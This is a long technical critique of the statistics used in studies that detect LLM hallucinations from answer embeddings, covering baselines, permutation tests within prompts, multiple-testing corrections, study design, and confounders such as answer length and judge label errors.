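The paper doesn't state which class is positive, but *SOCRATES-300K* (2026), the data set published with it, codes hallucinated answers as 1 and true ones as 0. The scores are also consistent only with hallucinated answers being the positive class. For Mistral-7B, an accuracy of 86.8% and an F1 of 92.1% imply that correctly identified positives make up about 77% of all answers, but only 12.4% of Mistral's answers are true.

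A rule that labels every answer "hallucinated" has an accuracy equal to the hallucination rate, h. Its recall is 1 and its precision is h, so its F1 is 2h/(1 + h). At the average hallucination rate of 80.9%, its F1 is 89.4%. The table compares this rule with APORIA's classifier. The rule's F1 scores are calculated from the published hallucination rates, and Ricco and colleagues do not report them.

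| Model | Accuracy, always "hallucinated" | Accuracy, APORIA | F1, always "hallucinated" | F1, APORIA | Ratio after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.6 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 92.1 | 7.45 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 86.9 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 9.53 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 86.3 | 88.3 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 7.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.9 | 86.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 6.51 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 84.8 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 94.1 | 9.44 |
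| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.4 | 89.1 | 89.7 | 92.5 | 7.71 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.5 | 85.5 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 7.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.0 | 85.0 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 6.16 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 73.4 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 5.29 |
| Phi-4 | 66.4 | 85.2 | 79.8 | 84.0 | 5.82 |
| Average | 80.9 | 87.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 7.26 |

The comparison is fair only if the rates cover the questions that the study kept. The paper's wording suggests this, and the published figures support it. For Yi-1.5-9B, 47% of the 2022 questions dropped out because they had fewer than five answers of one kind, so their hallucination rates were above 97% or below 3%. If the average of 88.1% for that year included them, the rates would have a standard deviation of at least 8.7 points, but the published value is 8.5. (The accuracy figures presumably cover the same questions, although one caption mentions all 200.)

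On average, APORIA's classifier gains 6.3 points in accuracy and 1.3 in F1 over the constant rule. An F1 above 90%, which the abstract presents as a main result, is weak evidence of separation because the constant rule also exceeds 90% for five of the ten models. The gain in accuracy is better evidence. If F and G were equal for every question, no classifier could beat always predicting the more common label on average, and the gain is averaged over more than 1,500 combinations of model and question.

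APORIA's gain for Phi-4 is smaller than it appears in the table. Phi-4's hallucination rate varies so much between questions that, for some questions, most answers are true. If those rates are roughly normally distributed, a rule that assigns every answer its question's more common label would be right about 73% of the time. Measured against that rule, APORIA's gain drops from 19 points to about 12.

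The classifier's accuracy on Mistral's answers is slightly below the baseline, but the two groups could still differ. If the classifier recognised half of Mistral's true answers, it would need to get 92% of the hallucinated ones right to reach 86.8% overall, and its balanced accuracy would be 71%, well above chance. The published averages aren't enough to calculate the real balanced accuracy reliably, but they suggest that the classifier misses many of Mistral's true answers. It gives negative scores to answers that fit the hallucinated group better than the true group, and Mistral's true answers average −0.1.

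The last column of the table gives another reason to doubt the ratio. SOLAR-10.7B and Phi-4 have the lowest ratios after projection but the largest gains in accuracy. Data piling could explain this pattern, because chance alone produces a higher ratio when the groups are less balanced. In the round cloud with a typical distance of 5, random labels give a ratio of about 19 when the groups have 75 answers each, 24 when they have 29 and 121, and 52 when they have 5 and 145. Models that hallucinate more would then tend to have higher ratios even if their groups were no easier to tell apart.

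The claim that 30 to 50 labelled answers are enough also looks weaker when compared with the baseline. With 15 labels per question, average accuracy is 78.6%, below that of the constant rule. It rises to 81.1% with 20 labels, 83.7% with 30 and 85.9% with 50. Average F1 is 87.9% with 30 labels and 89.7% with 50, so it matches the constant rule's F1 only at about 50 labels. These results may be slightly optimistic because Ricco and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best classification performance, but the effect is probably small because they used a single value for all models.

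Among the other detectors in the study, INSIDE and Semantic Entropy do worse than always answering "hallucinated". The ICML slides by Ricco and colleagues list accuracies of 71.0% for INSIDE, 78.5% for Semantic Entropy and 82.0% for SelfCheckGPT. Ordinary linear regression on the full embeddings reaches 87.8%, about the same as APORIA. This is expected because least-squares regression on two labels finds the same direction as Fisher's discriminant.

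On the CoQA questions, the classifier's average accuracy is 98.1%, far above the 66.3% for always answering "hallucinated". Choosing each question's more common label would score higher than that baseline, but the published rates don't show by how much. CoQA answers are short, and the models probably repeated many of them word for word. If the same text is in both the training and the test set, a classifier can label it correctly by recognising it. Such a classifier is useful for labelling more answers to the same question, but its accuracy is weak evidence that hallucinated answers share a region of the embedding space.

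### Clusters tested on the data that produced them

The same error can occur without a classifier, for example when an analyst groups the data with k-means, a clustering algorithm, and then tests whether the clusters have different centres. If 150 points come from a single one-dimensional normal distribution, k-means with two clusters splits them roughly in the middle. A t test between the halves then gives a t statistic of about 16 and a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. A permutation test that only shuffles the cluster labels fails in the same way, because k-means would not have produced the shuffled groups.

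Splitting the data does not solve this. The analyst could find clusters in one half and assign each point in the other half to the nearer cluster, but the assignments would still depend on where the points lie, so the groups would differ in position by construction.

In 2020, Lucy Gao, Jacob Bien and Daniela Witten proposed a remedy for hierarchical clustering, which builds clusters by merging smaller ones. Their test measures how unusual the distance between two cluster means is among data sets in which the algorithm would have found the same clusters.

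1. Measure the distance between the two cluster means.
2. Move the clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their means, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Find all the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters.
4. Considering only those distances, compute the probability under the null hypothesis of one at least as large as the observed distance.

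Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means in 2022. When k-means splits a single cloud of points in half, the two clusters touch, and moving them closer would change which points are grouped together. The observed distance is therefore near the smallest that would produce the same clusters, so the p-value is usually not small.

The original version of this approach, called selective inference, assumes that the points are normally distributed around their means, with independent coordinates of equal variance, which isn't true of embeddings. It also requires an algorithm that the analyst can apply to the altered data. That rules out picking clusters by eye on a UMAP plot, which can also split a single group of points into several.

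When truth labels are available, a simpler option is to find clusters without looking at the labels and then test whether truth and cluster membership are related. If k-means divides 150 answers into two clusters of 75, and 22 of the 29 true answers are in the same cluster, shuffling the truth labels gives a p-value below 0.01. This test is valid because k-means did not use the labels. If the analyst instead colours the map by truth label and chooses the cluster that seems to have the highest share of hallucinated answers, each shuffle must repeat that search for the most extreme cluster.

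## When is the p-value valid if answers share a prompt?

A permutation p-value is valid if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. One model's repeated answers to one prompt normally meet this condition, because each is a separate draw with the same settings. But most studies use many prompts, and two answers to the same prompt usually have much more similar embeddings than answers to different prompts, because they share a topic, repeat the question's words and name the same few candidates.

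Label errors can also repeat within a prompt. When Ricco and colleagues checked the labels in APORIA, 31 of the 121 disagreements between Claude and the human annotators came from prompts where Claude consistently misjudged an answer. For example, Claude accepted *Parasite* every time as the winner of the 2020 BAFTA for best film, although *1917* had won. Collecting more answers to that prompt would only repeat the error.

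### The design effect

Suppose half the variance of the embeddings comes from differences between prompts. Two answers to the same prompt then have a correlation ρ of 0.5, while answers to different prompts are uncorrelated. With m answers per prompt, the variance of a group's mean is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In Ricco's 2025 study, each group had up to 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, and a full group of 1,024 answers would determine the group's mean only as precisely as about 120 independent answers (1,024/8.5). Even unlimited answers to the same 64 prompts would be equivalent to at most 64/0.5 = 128 independent ones. Doubling the number of prompts would double the effective number of independent answers.

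This calculation is an illustration for means, and dividing the number of answers by 8.5 would not correct the p-value of an MMD test. MMD averages a kernel over pairs of answers, and a shared prompt changes both the similarity within a pair and the dependence between pairs.

Benchmark comparisons of language models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these comparisons, provides standard errors that account for repeated samples. It cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for how large the problem is.

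### When a pooled test detects the topic

Suppose a model gives 150 answers to a question about the Nobel Peace Prize, 135 of them hallucinated, and 150 answers to a question about a film award, 15 of them hallucinated. Suppose also that truth has no relation to the embedding within either question. In the pooled data, 90% of the hallucinated answers are about the Nobel Prize, compared with 10% of the true ones. Shuffling all 300 labels together would put about half the Nobel answers in each group, so the real labelling would look extreme and the test would reject because of the difference in topic.

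Hallucination rates often vary with the topic. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on a set of factual questions was close to 0 or 1 in many subject domains. Question format matters too, since guessing between two options is right at least half of the time.

Even if hallucination rates were unrelated to topic over all possible prompts, a finite set of prompts would show some relation by chance. Let h be the average hallucination rate and s its standard deviation over prompts. The variance of the difference between the two pooled means then exceeds what free shuffling assumes by a factor of about

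1 + (m s²/(h(1 − h)) − 1)ρ.

In APORIA, h averages 80.9% and s averages 12.5 percentage points. With 150 answers per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the factor is about 8. A two-sided test on one coordinate at the 5% level would then reject about half of the time, even if truth and embedding were unrelated within every prompt. With the figures for Phi-4, whose hallucination rate varies most, the factor is about 19 and the test would reject about 65% of the time. (APORIA avoids this problem because it tests each combination of model and prompt separately.)

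If every prompt has the same hallucination rate, s is zero and the factor drops to 1 − ρ, so free shuffling makes the test too conservative. The false-positive rate rises only if both the embeddings and the labels depend on the prompt. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) found the same pattern in simulations based on family studies, where siblings correspond to answers to one prompt. Free shuffling kept the false-positive rate at 5% when either the measurements or the tested variable was independent within families, but not when both were dependent.

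### Shuffling within each prompt

The simplest remedy is to shuffle labels only among answers to the same prompt.

1. Compute a statistic for each prompt, such as the energy distance between its true and hallucinated answers, and average it over prompts.
2. Shuffle the labels separately within each prompt, keeping its numbers of true and hallucinated answers.
3. Recompute the average.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, and calculate the p-value as in an ordinary permutation test.

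If the data include several models, the analyst shuffles the true and hallucinated labels within each combination of model and prompt. Otherwise the test may detect differences between models rather than between true and hallucinated answers.

The null hypothesis is that true and hallucinated answers have the same distribution within every prompt. A rejection means that the two distributions differ for at least one prompt. This conclusion generalises to new answers by the same model to the same prompts, but not to new prompts.

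Winkler and colleagues found that restricted shuffling kept the false-positive rate at 5% but lost a little power when free shuffling would also have been valid. They then applied both methods to brain scans of about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, they found a few significant associations between body size and the thickness or area of the cortex, but none remained significant when they restricted the shuffling to preserve family structure.

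### Swapping labels by prompt

When two models answer the same questions equally often, as in Ricco's 2025 study, the analyst can instead treat each question as a unit.

1. Compute the statistic with the real model labels.
2. Toss a coin for each question. If it lands heads, swap the two models' labels for all answers to that question.
3. Recompute the statistic, repeat, and calculate the p-value as before.

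*Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability. With 64 questions there are 2⁶⁴ patterns of swaps, but with five questions there are only 32. Swapping every question gives the same distance as swapping none, so the smallest possible p-value with five questions is 2/32, or about 0.06.

Swapping by prompt tests a different null hypothesis from shuffling within prompts. Suppose that, for each question, each model draws one answer at random from the same list and repeats it 16 times. The two models' answers to most questions will differ, so shuffling within prompts will reject. But the differences are not consistent across questions, so swapping by prompt will reject only at the nominal rate. A rejection from swapping by prompt therefore generalises to new questions of the same kind, for the same two models.

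The scheme rarely works for truth labels within one model. Winkler and colleagues note that blocks can be swapped only if they have the same size and internal structure, but a typical APORIA prompt has 29 true answers and 121 hallucinated ones.

### One statistic per prompt

A third scheme reduces each prompt to a single number and tests those numbers.

1. For each prompt, compute a number that would average zero if the groups did not differ, such as the mean distance within the hallucinated group minus the mean distance within the true group.
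2. Treat the prompts, not the answers, as the observations.
3. Test whether the average over prompts is zero, for example with a t test or by flipping the signs of the numbers at random.

The result generalises to new prompts if the tested prompts are a random sample from the same population. Sign flipping also assumes that the numbers are distributed symmetrically around zero under the null hypothesis. Unequal group sizes can violate this assumption. With more than a hundred prompts, a t test is usually a safe alternative.

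The Wasserstein distance W is always positive, so it is not suitable in its raw form. Subtracting the prompt's average W under shuffled labels solves this. Ricco and colleagues published enough figures for a rough test of this kind. For Gemma-2-27B, W averages 0.83 with the real labels and 0.34 with shuffled ones, with standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.20. The standard deviation of the difference cannot exceed the sum of those two, 0.78. With about 170 prompts, the t statistic is therefore at least 0.49/(0.78/√170), or 8.2, and the same calculation gives higher values for the other nine models.

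The prompts are not fully independent, because each of the 100 templates appears once for 2020 and once for 2022. Even if the two versions always gave identical results, the t statistic would fall only to about 5.8. This is strong evidence for all ten models that within-group distances differ on average over prompts of this kind. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, mostly about sport and entertainment, so whether the result extends to other subjects is a matter of judgement.

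### Splitting training and test sets by prompt

How an analyst splits the data determines what a classifier's held-out accuracy measures. In both studies led by Ricco, the test answers came from the same prompts as the training answers, so the accuracy applies only to new answers to prompts the classifier was trained on. Estimating accuracy on new prompts requires a different split.

1. Assign whole prompts to the training or test set at random, keeping different versions of a template together.
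2. Fit the classifier and choose all its settings using only the training prompts.
3. Compute the AUC separately for each test prompt that has both kinds of answer.
4. Test whether these values average more than 0.5, treating prompts as the observations.

The third step matters because a classifier can beat chance on new prompts without distinguishing true answers from hallucinated ones. For example, it may learn that the model is bad at history and label every history answer as hallucinated. Answers to the same prompt share a subject, so the subject alone cannot raise the AUC within a prompt. Seo and colleagues found that existing methods for predicting hallucinations relied heavily on such information about the question, and that the advantage it gave them did not carry over to other kinds of questions.

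### Prompts with one label and prompts left out

If all the answers to a prompt have the same label, shuffling labels within the prompt changes nothing, so the prompt provides no evidence about whether true and hallucinated answers differ within prompts. When labels are shuffled across the whole pool, however, these prompts can have the most influence, because all their answers start in the same group.

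APORIA drops prompts with fewer than five true or fewer than five hallucinated answers. This removes 22.3% of prompts on average, ranging from 12.0% for SOLAR-10.7B to 41.5% for Yi-1.5-9B. The permutation test remains valid because the rule depends only on the numbers of true and hallucinated answers, which stay the same in every shuffle. Dropping prompts because their embeddings looked poorly separated would invalidate the test.

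But the rule changes which questions the results cover, and the change differs by model. Yi has the largest average W, but that average omits two fifths of its prompts, so part of its lead may come from which prompts were kept. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts kept for every model.

Ricco and colleagues selected prompts this way to study questions where the model has the relevant knowledge. Five correct answers out of 150 are weak evidence of knowledge when there are few possible answers. For example, one prompt asks which country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. A model that picked one of the 27 member states at random for each answer would have about a two-thirds chance of being right at least five times in 150.

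### Correcting for many tests

Testing 200 prompts separately at the 0.05 level would produce up to ten false positives on average if no prompt had a difference. Testing several models, layers and encoders increases that number. *evalci* corrects for every comparison it runs, not just the ones the user reports. Similarly, an analyst who examines 32 layers and describes only the best one needs to correct for all 32.

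With Bonferroni's correction for 200 prompts, a prompt passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025. With 100 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so no prompt can pass, however large the difference. Reaching the threshold takes at least 3,999 shuffles, and with that number a prompt passes only if no shuffle gives a statistic as large as the real one. A prompt whose exact p-value is 0.0001 would pass 67% of the time with 3,999 shuffles and about 95% of the time with 19,999. Testing each prompt at 32 layers would raise the minimum to 127,999 shuffles.

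More shuffles don't help if there are too few possible labellings. Two true and eight hallucinated answers can be labelled in only 45 ways, so the exact p-value cannot fall below 1/45. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the usual formula, (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b of the m shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, is exact if the shuffles come from distinct classes of equivalent labellings and none is equivalent to the real labelling. If shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than necessary, which is safe. The fraction b/m is unsafe because it can be zero when the exact p-value isn't. Phipson and Smyth point out that these false zeros stay significant after any correction for multiple testing.

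The **false discovery rate** is the average share of false positives among significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit it to 5%.

1. Sort the k p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05i/k.
3. Declare the first i results significant.

With 200 prompts and 100 shuffles, the threshold first reaches the smallest possible p-value, 1/101, at i = 40. The procedure therefore declares either no prompts significant or at least 40. It is less strict than Bonferroni's correction because it allows a few false positives in a long list of significant results. Its standard guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. Bonferroni's correction remains valid under any dependence, including when different layers are tested on the same answers.

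In APORIA's uncorrected results, the permutation test was significant in 65.4% of the combinations of model and prompt. On average, at most about 5% of all combinations could be false positives, so the false discovery rate should be no more than about 8%. This implies that at least about 64% of the combinations have a real difference. With 10 answers per prompt, 7.3% of the combinations were significant, and up to two thirds of those results could be false.

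A single combined test, such as the averaged statistic with within-prompt shuffling, checks only for a difference somewhere among the prompts, so it needs no correction for their number. For most purposes, 999 shuffles are enough. A combined test is much more powerful than separate tests when many prompts have small differences. Suppose each of 200 independent prompts has a test statistic with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5 instead of 0. Separate one-sided tests with Bonferroni's correction would detect a difference in only 0.3 prompts on average, while a test on the average statistic would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis.

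Bonferroni's correction can also be more powerful than the combined test. If one prompt's statistic has a mean of 5 and the other 199 prompts have no difference, Bonferroni's correction detects that prompt's difference 94% of the time, but the combined test rejects only about 10% of the time.

An analyst who tests several layers and encoders can use the largest statistic over all of them, provided that each shuffle is applied to every layer and encoder at once and the largest statistic is recomputed each time. The analyst must first put the statistics on a common scale, or the layer with the longest vectors will dominate.

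None of these corrections can make an invalid p-value valid. Ricco's 2025 study ran 210 rank-sum tests and reported no correction, but the larger problem is that each test treated distances as independent even when they involved the same answer.

### Choosing the numbers of prompts and answers

For a claim about new prompts, the precision of the result depends on two kinds of variation. Let τ be the standard deviation of the real difference over prompts, and let σ²/m be the variance that comes from having only m answers per prompt. With k prompts, the variance of the average difference is

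(τ² + σ²/m)/k.

Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both. The table gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, assuming an average difference of 0.2, τ = 0.5 and σ = 3.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 226 | 2,260 |
| 30 | 108 | 3,240 |
| 150 | 61 | 9,150 |

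Even with unlimited answers per prompt, the study would need 50 prompts. The design with 10 answers per prompt uses the fewest answers in total, but it requires the most prompts, and many of them would have too few true answers. At APORIA's average hallucination rate, a prompt with 30 answers has a 30% chance of yielding fewer than five true ones. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 46 answers, and more if the hallucination rate varies between prompts.

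An analyst can choose the numbers as follows.

1. Decide whether the claim concerns new answers to the same prompts or new prompts. The first mainly needs more answers per prompt, and the second more prompts.
2. Run a pilot study, for example with 20 prompts and 50 answers each, to estimate the hallucination rates, the size of the difference and how much it varies between prompts.
3. Choose enough answers per prompt for most prompts to have several of each kind.
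4. Calculate the number of prompts and add a margin for those that will drop out. To keep 108 prompts when 22.3% drop out, the study must start with 139.
5. Check the plan by simulation. Draw whole prompts with replacement from the pilot data, draw answers within them, run the planned test and count how often it rejects. Repeat with labels shuffled within prompts, which should give a rejection rate of about 5%.
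6. Fix the encoder, layer, statistic, exclusion rule and number of shuffles, then collect new data for the main test.

*evalci* can calculate sample sizes with a formula or by simulation, including for models that tend to get the same items wrong. It only covers differences in accuracy between two models, so a study of embeddings needs its own simulation. A pilot with 20 prompts gives only a rough estimate of τ, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a value perhaps 30% higher. In the example with 30 answers per prompt, this raises the number of prompts from 108 to 142.

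## Is the difference due to hallucination or to something else?

A valid p-value can show that answers labelled true and answers labelled hallucinated have different embeddings, but not why. The groups may also differ in length, style or the model that wrote them, and any such confounder could produce the difference by itself, as could errors in the labels.

### The generating model

In their 2025 study, Ricco and colleagues labeled answers by the model that produced them, counting Llama 2's answers as hallucinated and Llama 3's as true. No statistical adjustment can therefore separate the effect of truth from the effect of the model.

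The labels are doubtful. The paper's link for Llama 3 leads to the base model Llama-3.1-8B, which Ricco and colleagues tested again in APORIA. In that test, Claude labelled 81.4% of the Llama model's answers as hallucinated, although the questions concerned events within the Llama model's training period. The 2025 questions were more open and may have been easier to answer without error. But if the hallucination rate was similar, fewer than a fifth of the answers in the "true" group were true.

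A better design would also ask both models about events before September 2022, which both could have learned about in training. If Llama 2's answers were more scattered than Llama 3's by the same amount for events before and after that date, the models' writing styles would be enough to explain the difference. Only a larger difference for the later events could be evidence about hallucination.

### Hallucinations written on request

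Using one model for both groups doesn't rule out other causes if the two groups come from different instructions. *A novel hallucination classification framework* used Llama 3.1 to write correct answers under one prompt and invented ones under another. Both prompts set a length of 50 to 70 words, which limits differences in length. But a model told to invent something may choose a more conspicuous falsehood than it would produce by mistake, or write in a different tone.

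Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, measured how much such constructed data can mislead. They tested 22 detection methods on six data sets. In four of these, the input to the model already contained a correct and a hallucinated answer, and in the other two a model answered freely. Their control scored each answer only by how many words it shares with the reference answer. Its AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.98 on the four constructed data sets and was about 0.50 on the other two. A method can therefore score well on the constructed data without measuring anything about the model's uncertainty. The control's high scores don't prove that style alone reveals the label, because the control uses the reference answer, which a real detector would not have.

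On the freely generated answers, most methods performed close to chance. All 22 had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents. On the other set, HaluBench, two classifiers trained on hidden states reached about 0.91. But HaluBench covers several subject areas, and the researchers split it into training and test sets by label only, so the classifiers may have learned which subjects the model gets wrong.

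### Answer length

Longer answers have more room for errors. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing a false statement, a three-sentence answer would be entirely true 73% of the time, and a ten-sentence answer only 35%. In APORIA, the prompt included a request for added details and answers could run from 10 to 512 tokens, so length could strongly affect the labels.

Several studies have found a strong relation between length and hallucination:

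- *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that for one model, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of the answers to 85% in the longest.
- *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used questions from three collections and two models, sampling ten answers to each question. The mean or standard deviation of answer length often predicted hallucination as well as Semantic Entropy, a method that groups sampled answers by meaning.
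- In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that describe chest X-rays, length alone had an AUC of 0.782. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the type of case to a length-only classifier raised its AUC by only 0.015.

The relation between length and hallucination does not always hold. In *HalluCXR*, length did not help detect hallucinations for questions with short, specific answers (AUC 0.449). The shortest fifth of all answers also had a higher hallucination rate than the next fifth (59.1% against 34.6%) because one of the models gave short answers that were often wrong. In that part of the data, length partly reflected which model had generated the answer.

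Length affects embeddings because a longer answer usually mentions more people, dates and events. If hallucinated answers vary more in length than true ones, their embeddings may also be more spread out, even if the falsehoods have no effect on where the embeddings lie.

Asking for answers of equal length, to control for length, can also change whether the answers are true. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt that requested a particular length and structure cut the hallucination rates of two instruction-tuned models from 83.6% to 12.3% and from 72.8% to 14.8%. A base model largely ignored the request, and its rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.4%. It is safer to keep one prompt and compare answers that happen to have similar lengths.

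### Style, refusals and topic

An analyst can measure the effect of style by testing how well the labels can be predicted from features that ignore what the text says. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses 27 such features, including sentence length and punctuation frequency, to tell machine-written from human text. The same probe would work with truth labels. In three collections of scientific texts, four formatting features (line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes) together gave an AUC of 0.943 to 0.997. Standardising the formatting removes this clue but can leave others. In two other collections, the human and machine texts hardly differed in formatting but were almost perfectly separable by vocabulary.

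The style of the question can matter too. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on data in which questions about people's professions tended to use one fixed template. Perplexity detected hallucinations almost perfectly when there was no link between these questions and the template. As the link became stronger, perplexity's performance collapsed and most other detectors also got worse.

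*The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinated, although "I don't know" contains no invented fact. Refusals tend to use similar wording, so they could form a compact cluster and move the centre of the hallucinated group. Ricco and colleagues avoided this in APORIA by leaving out 2,205 answers (0.7%) that Claude had classified as "not known". But they told Claude to count an answer that "does not answer the question" as hallucinated. Base models often drift off topic, so part of the measured difference may be between relevant and irrelevant text.

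Topic cannot explain a difference between true and hallucinated answers to the same prompt. When answers to different prompts are pooled, shuffling the labels within each prompt removes the effect of topic. But answers to the same prompt can contain different names, which could still explain a difference in their embeddings.

### One right answer, many wrong ones

In all 100 of APORIA's question templates, the answer is a person, team, country, work or other named thing. Most have exactly one right answer, such as the winner of the 2020 Tour de France, but many wrong ones. True answers to such a question therefore share a name, which could make them cluster even if hallucination had no effect of its own.

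Suppose an answer's embedding is the sum of a fixed vector for the name and random variation in phrasing, with total variance V. Suppose also that the vectors for any two names are a distance s apart. If a share qₖ of the answers in a group give name k, the average squared distance within the group is

2V + s²(1 − Σqₖ²).

Suppose the embeddings of answers that give the same name have variance V around their mean, and the means for any two names are a distance s apart. The average squared distance between two answers is then 2V for true answers, which all give one name, and 2V + 0.9s² for hallucinated answers divided equally among ten wrong names. The formula does not depend on whether the names are correct, so an analyst who put all the answers with one particular wrong name in the first group and all other answers in the second would find the same kind of difference.

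The shared-name explanation is compatible with Ricco and colleagues' hypothesis about scatter. It can also help with detection, since a model that keeps changing its answer is probably unreliable. But if it is correct, the difference comes from asking questions with one right answer, not from a property of false text.

The data could separate the two explanations if an analyst extracted the main name from each answer and made these comparisons within each prompt.

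| Comparison | If shared names explain the scatter | If hallucination itself causes scatter |
|---|---|---|
| True answers and answers that repeat one wrong name | Similar within-group distances | Longer distances among the wrong answers |
| True answers and answers with the right name but a false detail | Similar within-group distances | Longer distances among the answers with a false detail |
| Answers that repeat one wrong name and all other wrong answers | Longer distances among the others | Similar within-group distances |

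The first comparison is the most direct, but it needs prompts where a model repeats the same wrong name often enough to form a group. Equal numbers of answers in each group would make the test more reliable. This comparison can only test for a difference in scatter, because two groups with different names will normally have different centres whether or not either name is correct. The second comparison keeps the name fixed, but answers with false details may also be longer, so the analyst should match the groups for length.

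Widely shared misconceptions provide another test, because if a model's training data repeat the same mistake, its wrong answers should agree with one another. The question in APORIA about the 2020 BAFTA for best film is probably an example. Answers that named *Parasite* were labelled "true" although they were false. If they clustered as tightly as correct answers do on other prompts, that would support the shared-name explanation. The published results don't give the distances for individual prompts.

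APORIA may also underrepresent misconceptions. If a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, fewer than five of its 150 answers will be true and the prompt is excluded. A detector that relies on scatter would be most likely to miss these errors.

The CoQA replication also fits the shared-name explanation. Its answers are shorter, so the name or phrase that answers the question makes up more of the text. The ratio of between-group to within-group distance averages 2.11 there, compared with 1.13 in the main data. But the two data sets also differ in their models, sampling settings and labelling rule, so the comparison can't show whether the shorter answers caused the higher ratio.

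### What label errors do

In the human check of 1,000 APORIA answers, Claude had labelled 117 true answers as hallucinated and 4 hallucinated answers as true. Of the checked answers, 157 were labelled true and 843 hallucinated. The paper doesn't state whose labels these are, but only Claude's would be close to the overall hallucination rate. So by human judgement, 13.9% of the answers Claude labelled hallucinated were true, and 2.5% of those it labelled true were hallucinated. People accepted 270 answers as true, and Claude had rejected 43% of them.

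Some of these disagreements are more about the definition of a hallucination than about the facts. One answer correctly named Justin Thomas as the winner of the 2022 PGA Championship but gave a contradictory score. The human annotators accepted it, but if any false content counts as a hallucination, Claude was right to reject it.

Let e be the share of true answers in the group labelled hallucinated, and suppose that they are a random sample from the true distribution F. The labelled group then has the distribution (1 − e)G + eF, and its centre differs from that of F by

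(1 − e)(μ_G − μ_F).

When e = 0.139, label errors shrink the measured difference between the centres to 86% of the real one. They shrink MMD by the same factor and energy distance by the square of that factor, to 74%.

The effect on spread can go the other way. If the real groups have total variances V_F and V_G, and their centres are a distance Δ apart, the labelled hallucinated group has variance

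(1 − e)V_G + eV_F + e(1 − e)Δ².

The last term arises because the group now contains answers from two places. Suppose both real groups have variance V and Δ² is 4V. The labelled hallucinated group then has a variance of 1.48V, so it looks 48% more scattered than the true group although the real groups are equally spread. (Including the few errors in the other direction reduces the excess to about 35%.)

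Ricco and colleagues treat the separation they observe as a lower bound on the real separation. If labelling errors are random, this is correct for the distance between the centres, MMD and energy distance, but not for APORIA's main statistic, which compares distances within the two groups. When F and G have the same shape but different centres, the real value of that statistic is zero, and mixing true answers into the hallucinated group makes it positive.

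The judge's errors also tend to remove the more varied answers from the true group, since 40 of the 121 disagreements involved unrequested information, 27 involved minor inaccuracies and 11 involved repetition of the prompt. As an extreme example, if true and hallucinated answers had the same normal distribution on a line and the judge wrongly rejected the 43% of true answers furthest from the centre, the group labelled hallucinated would have about two and a half times the standard deviation of the group labelled true.

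The 1,000 checked answers are too few to repeat the distance analysis with human labels, because they average one for every two combinations of model and prompt. Labeling all 150 answers by hand for a few dozen combinations would be more informative.

Label errors are probably a larger problem in the CoQA replication, which labelled an answer as true if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was at least 0.5. The score is

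2L/(r + a),

where r and a are the lengths of the reference and the answer in words, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. An answer that contains the whole reference has L = r, so it passes only if it is at most three times as long as the reference. If the reference is a two-word name, a correct answer of seven words counts as hallucinated. The rule thus makes length part of the definition of truth.

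*The Illusion of Progress* tested ROUGE-L with a more lenient threshold of 0.3. Three people judged each of 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. They judged 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinated to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that the LLM judge marked as hallucinated. Replacing ROUGE labels with an LLM judge's also changed how well detectors seemed to work. For Mistral on one set of questions, the AUC of perplexity as a detector fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

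### Controlling for a confounder

**Matching** is the simplest way to control for length. The analyst pairs each true answer with a hallucinated answer of nearly equal length, given by the same model to the same prompt, and then swaps labels at random within the pairs. Pairing also makes the groups equal in size, so unequal spread distorts a comparison of their centres much less. But with 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, at least 92 hallucinated answers go unused.

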